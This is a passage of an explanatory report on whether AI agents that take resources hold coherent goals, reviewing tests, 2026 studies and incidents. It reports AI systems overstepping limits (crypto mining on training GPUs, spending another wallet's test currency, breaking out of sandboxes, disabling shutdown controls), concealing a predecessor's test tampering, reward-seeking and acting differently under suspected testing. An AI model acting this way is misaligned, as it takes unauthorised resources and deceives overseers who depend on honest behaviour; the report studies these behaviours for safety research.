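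Readers can judge how typical a transcript is if the report also gives the total number of runs and how many resembled it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes some startling transcripts of models reasoning about how to please their graders, but labels them as cherry-picked and bases its conclusions on rates over hundreds of runs.

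### Six tests

The data center's operators can change the agent's situation so that the rival explanations predict different behavior, without waiting for more claims.

They could *make the resource useless*. Suppose they leave the idle processors on the status report but tell the agent, truthfully, that the processors can't run any program and will be scrapped tonight. An agent that wants processors as a means to something else will stop claiming them. If the claims stop, that is strong evidence against a habit of claiming whatever is idle. If the claims continue, either a habit or a terminal goal of having processors could explain them.

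Researchers could close and grade the job while the agent still has an hour to run. An agent that claimed processors to finish the job or improve its grade would then have no further use for them, so continued claims would count against both explanations. An agent acting from habit would also keep claiming processors, as long as the report still listed idle ones.

The operators could *offer a different means* by setting a job with no idle processors but with a fund for buying computing time elsewhere. A habit that formed around status reports probably won't carry over to the fund. An agent that uses the fund is responding to what processors are useful for, though that could just be getting a higher grade.

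If evaluators penalize each claim on extra processors, for example by taking a few points off the grade, an agent seeking a high score will claim them only when the extra speed earns back the points. An agent with a long-range use for processors should accept a lower grade to get them, up to a limit, and that limit should rise when the processors are more powerful. An agent that claims processors out of habit would probably keep claiming them regardless of the penalty.

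The most direct test of coherence is *whether resources acquired in separate jobs serve one end*. If processors from the video job and the invoice job later run parts of the same program, and neither job called for it, explanations that treat each job separately fail. A habit of claiming processors doesn't explain this shared use either. Finding no such program is weaker evidence against a coherent goal, because an agent that keeps no memory or files between jobs may be unable to coordinate them.

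Finally, the operators could *check trade-offs for consistency* by varying prices, as in the GARP test. This would expose an agent that acts at random. Repeating the test with humbler job descriptions would also help detect imitation, which is otherwise hard to rule out because a model playing an ambitious AI may even leave useless processors alone, as an agent with a coherent goal would.

| Test | Long-range goal that processors serve | Habit | Score-seeking | Needs of one job |
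|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors become useless | Stops | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Job graded early | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Fund instead of processors | Uses fund | Ignores fund | Uses fund if it raises the grade | Uses fund if the job needs it |
| Claims lower the grade | Pays, within limits | Ignores the cost | Claims only if the grade still rises | Claims what the job needs |
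| Processors from separate jobs | Work toward one end | Serve no common end | Serve no common end | Serve no common end |

No row of the table separates the goal from all three rivals except the last, which the operators may not be able to observe. Combinations do better. Suppose the observer's 90% for the rivals consists of 45% for habit and 22.5% each for score-seeking and the needs of each job, and that these make the nine claims 95%, 70% and 60% likely, which averages to the 80% used above. Suppose also that each prediction in the table comes true nine times in ten, independently of the others. The agent stops claiming processors when they are useless and, in a separate test, goes on claiming useful ones after its job has been graded:

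| | At the start | After the nine claims | After it stops claiming useless processors | After it also continues past grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range goal | 10% | 12% | 22% | 54% |
| Habit | 45% | 52% | 11% | 27% |
| Score-seeking | 22.5% | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Needs of each job | 22.5% | 17% | 31% | 9% |

The second test alone would have raised the probability of a coherent goal only to 17%, because an agent acting from habit is just as likely to pass it as one with a goal. Two well-chosen tests change the odds much more than another ninety claims in ordinary jobs would.

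### Removing one reason at a time

Aditya and Gerson took this approach with a real model in a 2026 study of what they call model forensics. They gave Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, an email to investors and asked it to make the pitch as compelling as possible. An internal legal file revealed that the company's main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

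They then removed possible reasons one by one. Having the company track vehicles instead of people took away most of the ethical problem and cut whistleblowing from 65% to 35%. Removing the legal concerns cut it by about ten percentage points, as did removing the risk to investors. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together.

Some reasons had little visible effect until others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, but once the researchers had removed most of the other reasons, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The data center's operators could easily overlook a reason in the same way. If they dropped the deadline while the agent's instructions still included "use available capacity", the agent's claims might not change, and the operators would wrongly conclude that the deadline didn't matter.

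Kimi's disclosures also depended on the recipient. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A model that only objected to surveillance would have disclosed it at more similar rates, so Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was partly protecting people about to make a financial decision. Kimi could still have a coherent goal, since a single utility function can give weight to both investors and victims of surveillance. But an observer who inferred one motive from a few emails could be badly wrong.

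Asking the model about its motives was of limited use. When it had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in every case and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical content had a much larger effect than removing the risk to investors. Its answers matched the experimental results better when it had to rank its motives.

Another of their cases resembles loyalty among copies of a model. DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier instance of itself admitted to making a test artificially easy, to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, compared with 7.4% when a human developer had done the same thing for the same reason. The same change reduced other models' rates by half at most. In its written reasoning, R1 often argued that it was the same model and so should be consistent.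 When the researchers repeatedly removed such sentences as R1 wrote them, concealment fell to 33%. A wish to be consistent with a predecessor is a narrower motive than a shared plan, but the two could look identical in a log.

These methods work best when one simple factor is decisive. It is also hard to be sure which factors a prompt edit has changed. A story about tracking vehicles instead of people, for instance, may be less dramatic as well as less unethical.

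### Changing what the agent believes

A capable model may notice that someone has changed its situation to test it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between a grader's stated preference and a user's, took it for a test, and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded that. To avoid this, the researchers put the information in synthetic documents instead of the prompt. These invented memos, articles and transcripts describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences.

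The researchers train two copies of a model. One learns that the grader prefers some feature *f* and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measurement is the difference in how often the copies produce *f*:

R(grader wants *f*, developer wants not-*f*) − R(grader wants not-*f*, developer wants *f*).

The researchers had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style because the documents said EU law required it. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law.

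One test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise is the way to complete the task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so the researchers compare log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), for their coding-style tests. On that scale, the gap between the two conditions here is about 4.2 for the late version and about 0.7 for the early one.

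Two tests give good reason to think that the method measures what it should. The researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the one trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favor of the grader on one choice of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. A null result on a new model might therefore mean only that training on the documents hadn't worked.

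The method could identify score-seeking in the data center agent. One copy would learn that graders reward speed while the company wants idle processors left alone, and the other would learn the opposite. If the copies' claims followed the graders' preference, the operators would know that the agent cared about its grade, but not why. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification, but their measure gives both the same score. An agent with a long-range goal could belong to the second group.

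A different pair of beliefs might help here. One copy could learn that the agent keeps control of claimed processors after a job, and the other that the company takes them back as soon as the job ends. A pure score-seeker would have no reason to treat these cases differently, but an agent with long-range plans for the processors would. Nobody seems to have tried this, though the researchers suggest using the technique for dispositions other than reward-seeking.

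### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Several groups have proposed formal measures of how goal-directed a system is. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a likelihood ratio. For a policy π₀ it is

*G*(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward function) / P(π₀ | random policy).

The numerator is the probability of getting π₀ by drawing a reward function at random and choosing a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting π₀ by drawing from all policies at random. The 1.5 to 1 ratio favoring the optimizer over the coin-flipper at the fork was of this kind. Listing every policy is rarely practical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies drawn each way. If it assigns π₀ a probability *p* of having come from a reward function, then *G* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

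They tested this in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clues were that goal-directed policies seldom stayed in the same state and tended to visit states with many exits. The theorems of Turner and his colleagues link both traits to power-seeking. An agent that acquires resources will therefore score highly because it acquires them, so a high score is poor evidence that a coherent goal is the cause. The measure also compares goal-directed behavior with random behavior, which is the weakest alternative. Another version compares reward functions that are zero almost everywhere with ordinary ones, which comes closer to detecting long-range planning. Using either version exactly requires a complete map of the environment and the agent's whole policy.

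MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a utility function predicts what the system does. They don't assume that the system is perfect. For a single decision, they consider all policies of the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]),

where *d* is the action, *s* is what the system observes and β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. These are the most random policies that achieve a given expected utility, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. With *n* available actions,

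MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)].

The score therefore measures how much better the utility function predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always does, it scores log 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions.

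The measure can distinguish a habit from a goal only if circumstances vary. Suppose the data center agent always chooses "claim" over "release", and "claim" always adds processors. The agent gets the full 0.69 for wanting processors. Now suppose the software swaps the effects of the two commands in half of the jobs, and the agent can see which version it has. An agent that wants processors changes its command to match and still scores 0.69, while one that always picks "claim" scores 0 because the utility function predicts the wrong command in half of the jobs.

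MEG also depends on which variables you let the utility function use. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, so MEG can't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, the same sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A low score may mean only that the variables you chose don't capture the system's goal.

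A theorem in the paper explains why terminal and instrumental goals are so hard to tell apart. If an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome *T* only through intermediate variables *S*, its score for *S* is at least as high as its score for *T*. For example, if the agent can affect an outcome next year only through the processors it holds tonight, it will look at least as intent on holding the processors as on achieving that outcome. But the result also means that an observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a year.

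MacDermott and colleagues also found that optimal behavior scores lower for an easy goal than for a hard one, since many policies achieve an easy goal by accident. Taking processors that anybody could have taken is an easy goal. Computing the score requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so the data center's logs would not be enough.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A mouse running toward cheese fits this definition because it would change direction if it learned that the cheese had moved. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

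This definition also lets us separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse is on ice and sometimes slips. If we make its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, and it then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means. The same experiment resolves the ambiguity in the useless-processor test, because we can also change the command for claiming processors when we make them useless. An agent that wants processors for their own sake will look for the new command, while one that acts from habit will keep typing the old one.

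Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their objectives, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. The procedure therefore can't establish that something is a maximizer. The experimenter must also know the relevant variables, be able to alter how they affect one another, and make sure the agent learns of the changes. By their account, the agent is usually the trained policy together with its training process, because the policy alone can no longer adapt, while training under different conditions would have produced a different policy. Language models complicate this because they can be told in a sentence that the commands have changed, and so may adapt without further training.

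### Do language models have coherent utilities?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim to have found such preferences already. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

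P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

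Even taken at face value, the results don't show that models value power more as they become more capable. The models' utilities correlated moderately with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI, but this correlation did not increase with capability, and more capable models were more averse to coercive power. More capable models were, however, less willing to have their values changed.

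Critics have questioned both the coherence and its importance. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes, many of them from the same list, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The paper tested whether models chose A over a fixed alternative at least as often after each improvement, through all seven versions. On average, they did so in only 59.5% of cases. The same models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly, so they could rank the versions but didn't apply that ranking consistently.

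This is a harsh test, since one small dip counts as failure, and better versions did generally win more often. But the results cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3% with reasoning on, while the larger GPT-5.4 reached 58.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a related failure, in which adding an option plainly worse than an existing one often changed how likely models were to choose one original option over another.

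The format of the questions may create some of the coherence. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't show a preferential gap like the one between Thornley's egg and album. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas and reports those answers separately. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that surveys of models' cultural values may also measure the design of the survey rather than a property of the model.

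*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most relevant criticism here. Zhou and Ackerman first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low.

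| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so they could evidently vary the quality of their writing and weren't ignoring the sponsor. But they worked no harder for outcomes they had said they preferred, even saving 1,000 lives. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced ones. Still, an agent that acquires processors for the sake of an outcome has to care about that outcome while it works, and the models' stated preferences had no detectable effect on their effort.

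Imitation would also produce a coherent ranking. People write a great deal about which outcomes are better than others, and a model that has learned from this writing can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are therefore very weak evidence that a model has a long-range goal.

### Looking inside the model

Two agents that behave alike in every test the operators can run may still differ internally. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear models, called probes, to read an outcome's utility from the activity inside a language model. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activity therefore contains information about utility, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The probes could also be detecting the model's knowledge of how people rank outcomes rather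 than its own preferences.

Intervening on a model's internal representations provides stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on its model Claude Fable 5, in which probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. Unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is causal evidence that the model used the representation, and it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasoning.

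For the data center agent, the analogous finding would be an internal representation of some outcome that was active in every job, including the video and invoice jobs, and that influenced the agent's plans for processors. Researchers could then alter that representation. If the agent wanted processors for one lasting purpose, the change should redirect its claims on them in every job, including jobs unlike those in which researchers had found the representation. If the change affected only video jobs, the purpose was probably local to them. If a representation of "idle processor" triggered claims in every job, it would be the source of the habit.

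In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought such methods might reveal which variables to measure and might hold up better than behavioral tests when circumstances change, but they considered the field too young to rely on. As a compromise, they proposed computing MEG for utility functions that take the network's internal states as input. The problem of choosing variables would then arise inside the network, where there are many more of them.

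## How often do AI agents take resources in controlled tests, and why?

In controlled tests published in 2026, AI agents rarely took resources they weren't supposed to have. When they did, they usually seemed to need the resources for their task. Some of these tests record what agents do in simulated workplaces, and others what models say they would do in invented dilemmas, so their percentages aren't comparable.

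### When a shortcut is useful, useless or necessary

The best evidence about usefulness comes from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who use seven jobs. One is the job with the privileged graphics-processor account. In another, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can move some from another team's budget without the required approval. In a third, the agent can draw on a restricted reserve so that a ledger passes an audit. The other four offer shortcuts that keep something going, such as switching off the controls that will soon shut down the agent's machine or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

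Every job also has an official procedure. After each run, programs check the files and services to see whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut, so the main count doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's intentions. Ten models attempted each job three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 210 runs per variant and 1,680 overall.

| Variant | Conditions | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
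|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| B | As A, but someone is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| E | As D, with existential stakes added | 3 | 1.4% |
| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
| G | As F, but the shortcut doesn't help with the job | 1 | 0.5% |
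| H | As A, but the official procedure can't succeed | 37 | 17.6% |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1% of the total. That isn't quite a rate of disobedience, because 18 of those runs came from variants F and G, where the rules allowed the shortcut. In the five variants that clearly forbade it, agents took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, also 5.1%.

Variants F and G differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and making it useless eliminated 16 of the 17 cases. Agents that habitually used any available shortcut would have kept using it. The results therefore suggest that this behavior mostly depends on whether the shortcut is useful, although 17 cases across a few models and jobs is a small sample.

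Agents rarely took the shortcut in variant A, although it was useful there too. They took it about nine times as often when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Three AI models reviewed the logs of all 86 cases and judged that the shortcut served the job in 83, though no human validated their classifications. In 78 of those 83, the agent had written that the shortcut served the job, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. It had opened the relevant rules in 69, so ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases.

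We would expect this pattern if the needs of one job cause the behavior. Score-seeking would produce it too, since a grader would presumably reward a finished job. An agent with a long-range use for credits would have had a reason to take them in variant A as well, unless it thought the risk was too high. Comparing A with B might have shown such caution, but four cases against six are too few to tell.

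Most models did not take resources just because the task required them. In one pair of runs, the official procedure left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, with rates of about 17% each, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none.

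The study can't show that an agent pursues one goal across jobs. Each run starts on a fresh machine and the agent keeps no memory, so it can't take credits from one job and use them in another. Three of the seven jobs account for 73 of the cases. A general tendency to take resources might have spread the cases more evenly, but some shortcuts may be easier to find than others. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

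### Ten jobs on one machine

Azarm and colleagues gave their agents more room to pursue a goal across tasks. In *SysAdmin*, an agent works through ten tasks on the same Linux machine in one long conversation, so anything it installs during the second task is still there during the seventh. Each of seven models did this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the commands and the agents' stated reasoning. It looked for five things: resource acquisition, self-preservation, increasing autonomy, unauthorized changes to the environment, and concealment. It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, and human reviewers overturned 11 of those flags. The researchers then corrected the rates with the formula

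θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the share of tasks flagged, *q*₀ is the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly clears, and *q*₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that it catches. Here *q*₀ is 2,749/2,760, or about 0.996, and the researchers put *q*₁ at 1. The overall rate falls to 1.43%, which is just the 40 confirmed tasks. For individual models, the corrected rates run from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

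Setting *q*₁ to 1 assumes that the judge missed nothing. The reviewers first checked 51 unflagged tasks, then some more, and agreed with the judge each time. But after the first 51 checks, the judge could still have missed almost 6% of the unflagged tasks, or about 160, which is three times the number it flagged. The additional checks reduce how many it could have missed, but the true rate could still be noticeably higher than the corrected one.

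Resource acquisition had an average score of 0.87%, below the 2.38% for changes to the environment. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.7% and accounted for more than half of the resource total. Yet its corrected rate for all kinds of power-seeking is only 0.28%, so the scores for separate behaviors and the overall rates can't be measuring quite the same thing.

To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist when someone tried to stop it. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This suggests the judge can catch blatant cases, but it is weak evidence that it can catch subtle ones, and the judge was the same model as the agent.

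*SysAdmin* can't show whether agents take more power when it is more useful, because extra power is helpful but unnecessary in its tasks and no condition changes how helpful it is. The conditions vary whether the prompt threatens to terminate the agent if it passes fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether it warns that someone will review the work for shortcuts. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning alone and 15 with both, so the threat evidently didn't cause a large increase in power-seeking.

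It did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes noticed that its pass rate had slipped below 70% and went back to repair earlier tasks. Here a single aim connected several tasks, which separate runs can't show. But the prompt had supplied that aim, and Opus openly described what it was doing. Researchers could also use the shared machine to test whether resources from separate tasks serve a single goal that no one assigned, but Azarm's team only scored particular behaviors.

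The power-seeking rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer. Agents may take more resources when they are stuck, as they did in variant H, but longer tasks also give them more chances to do something the judge will flag.

### The same model at sixteen stages of training

Reinforcement learning might increase this behavior because it directly rewards success. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, such as the solution to a math problem.

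Every version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, and running copies of itself. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5.

| Stage of training | Answers counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
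| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate of instrumental answers also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers didn't test its intermediate stages.

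So reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase this model's tendency toward instrumental behavior. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct math and code offer little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Agents that learn by managing budgets or servers might develop differently.

The researchers caution that an instrumental answer doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere. Later training may have caused the fall in instrumental answers by removing a disposition, or only by making the model less likely to express it. The model also had nothing to acquire in this test, because it only wrote about what it would do. The researchers varied the training and kept the prompts fixed, so they can't show that acquisition depends on usefulness. They also can't show that the model pursues one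 goal across tasks, because each prompt assigns its own goal, such as making a climate conference a success or finishing a project on time.

### Newer models in a weakened sandbox

Developers now report related tests in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In one test, Anthropic put its models in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so they resemble variant H. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

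A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from a separate audit. Investigators in that audit looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Audit transcripts where suspicion influenced a choice |
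|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, because Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same suspicion score but used outside resources at very different rates. However, the suspicion scores and the rates come from different tests, and cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little indication of how suspicion changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

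OpenAI reports an even sharper fall. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test covers a failure that OpenAI already knew about, so the 0% rate may not hold in other situations where a model could overstep.

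### What else could produce these rates

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI lab in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to tell whether suspicion affected its behavior. The researchers also warn against using their rates to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that made models misbehave.

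Unclear instructions can make agents take shortcuts more often without changing what the agents want. Vague rules more than tripled the use of shortcuts between variants A and C. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated variant H with the two Gemini models and the three jobs that had produced the most cases, and saw the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models to report obstacles, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and giving them an accepted way to record that they were blocked each cut this to 4 of 18.

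Role-play is a greater worry for the OLMo-3 results. The prompt about the climate conference requests steps that people might not immediately notice, which comes close to requesting a story about a scheming AI. Alparslan and colleagues found that the framing of the prompts explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Framing can't easily explain why scores fell during training, because every version of the model answered the same prompts. Wiedermann-Möller's team tried to avoid role-play by putting the temptation in files and tools instead of the prompt, but they can't rule it out.

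AI judges also introduce errors. In *SysAdmin*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes finished a task, saw the name of the next one in the queue, guessed what it required and started work. The judge flagged some of this as power-seeking, but Azarm and colleagues attributed it to hallucination. For OLMo-3, a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average. The two agreed on 88% of the final version's answers but only 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked, so the height of that peak is quite uncertain.

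### Reading a high or a low rate

A high rate of resource-taking is weak evidence that an agent is a maximizer when the agent has no other way to finish the job. This is the case in variant H and the weakened sandbox, where an agent that cares only about the current job would also have reason to take what it needs. A high rate in variant G would have been harder to explain this way, but agents took resources in only one of 210 runs.

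A low rate doesn't rule out a maximizer either. Credits taken in one of these short jobs are worth nothing once the test machine disappears, so an agent with long-range plans might leave them alone. It might also behave well because it suspects a test. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts in the shortcut study clearly mention being tested, but an agent can suspect a test without writing that down.

Rare behavior is also easy to miss. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, but a model that takes a shortcut in one of every thousand such runs would still take none in 168 runs about 85% of the time.

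## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the agents' goals?

Researchers designed the tests behind these rates to see whether agents would take resources. In three cases that became widely known in 2026, agents took resources during ordinary training runs and ability tests that nobody had designed to tempt them. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, and people heard about them because they were striking. Records exist of what the agents did in all three cases and of what they wrote as they reasoned in two.

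### Processors diverted to mining

Teams at the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model, to do programming work as an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report that introduced it, drew wide press coverage in March 2026 because of one passage on safety. During training, the agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for the training run to mining cryptocurrency, or performing calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. Mining was not part of its training exercises or needed to complete them.

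The developers learned of this when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. They first suspected an outside intruder. Then they compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In the logs, they saw that the agent had issued the commands responsible. The developers describe the mining as one of the "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning.

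This evidence supports "side effect" much better than "instrumental". Matching the times can establish who started the mining, but "instrumental" implies that the mining was a means to an end, and none of the evidence identifies an end that the coins would have served. It would help to know whether the agent ever tried to spend the coins on more computing time, or whether episodes with mining earned higher scores. The developers may have used "instrumental" loosely, for behavior that an agent picks up while learning to use tools.

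The job didn't require mining, and score-seeking doesn't explain it well either, because coins don't improve a solution to a programming exercise. The mining was more plausibly a habit. In ROME's training, each attempt at an exercise runs over many turns and receives a single score, and the training algorithm then assigns credit to whole chunks of the interaction. A mining command that happened to occur in a successful attempt could have received some of that credit. This would explain how mining became more common, but not why the agent first tried it.

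Imitation could explain the first attempt at mining. Intruders often break into cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency, one of the most common uses of such access, and many texts online describe these break-ins. In one episode the agent also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, as intruders often do. Together, the two acts look like a plan to gain resources and independence, but also like a familiar kind of break-in.

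The amount of training also matters. ROME learned from over a million recorded attempts. Suppose an agent with no interest in money tries mining once in 100,000 attempts, perhaps while exploring at random. A million attempts would then include about ten cases of mining, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. The fact that mining occurred at all is therefore very weak evidence of a goal.

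The agents may still have had a coherent goal, since money helps with almost anything. But each exercise ran in its own sandbox, so an agent that wanted to use its earnings later would have had to store the key to them somewhere and find it again in another episode. The most useful fact to know would be where the coins went. If separate episodes paid into one account that the agent could reach, that would be good evidence that its goal extended beyond each exercise. The coins would have gone to a stranger if the agent had copied the account number from a tutorial.

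### A shortfall of worthless currency

On June 26, 2026, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included publishing small programs, called contracts, on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Publishing a contract there requires a fee, paid in a currency that has no value outside testing. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had not given the model any of this currency or allowed it to spend from accounts it might find by itself.

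The model took only what it needed. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* recounts that the model first tried the services that give developers free test currency. When those failed, it checked 362 accounts whose keys were already public, picked one with enough currency, and paid the fee from it, without moving anything to an account of its own.

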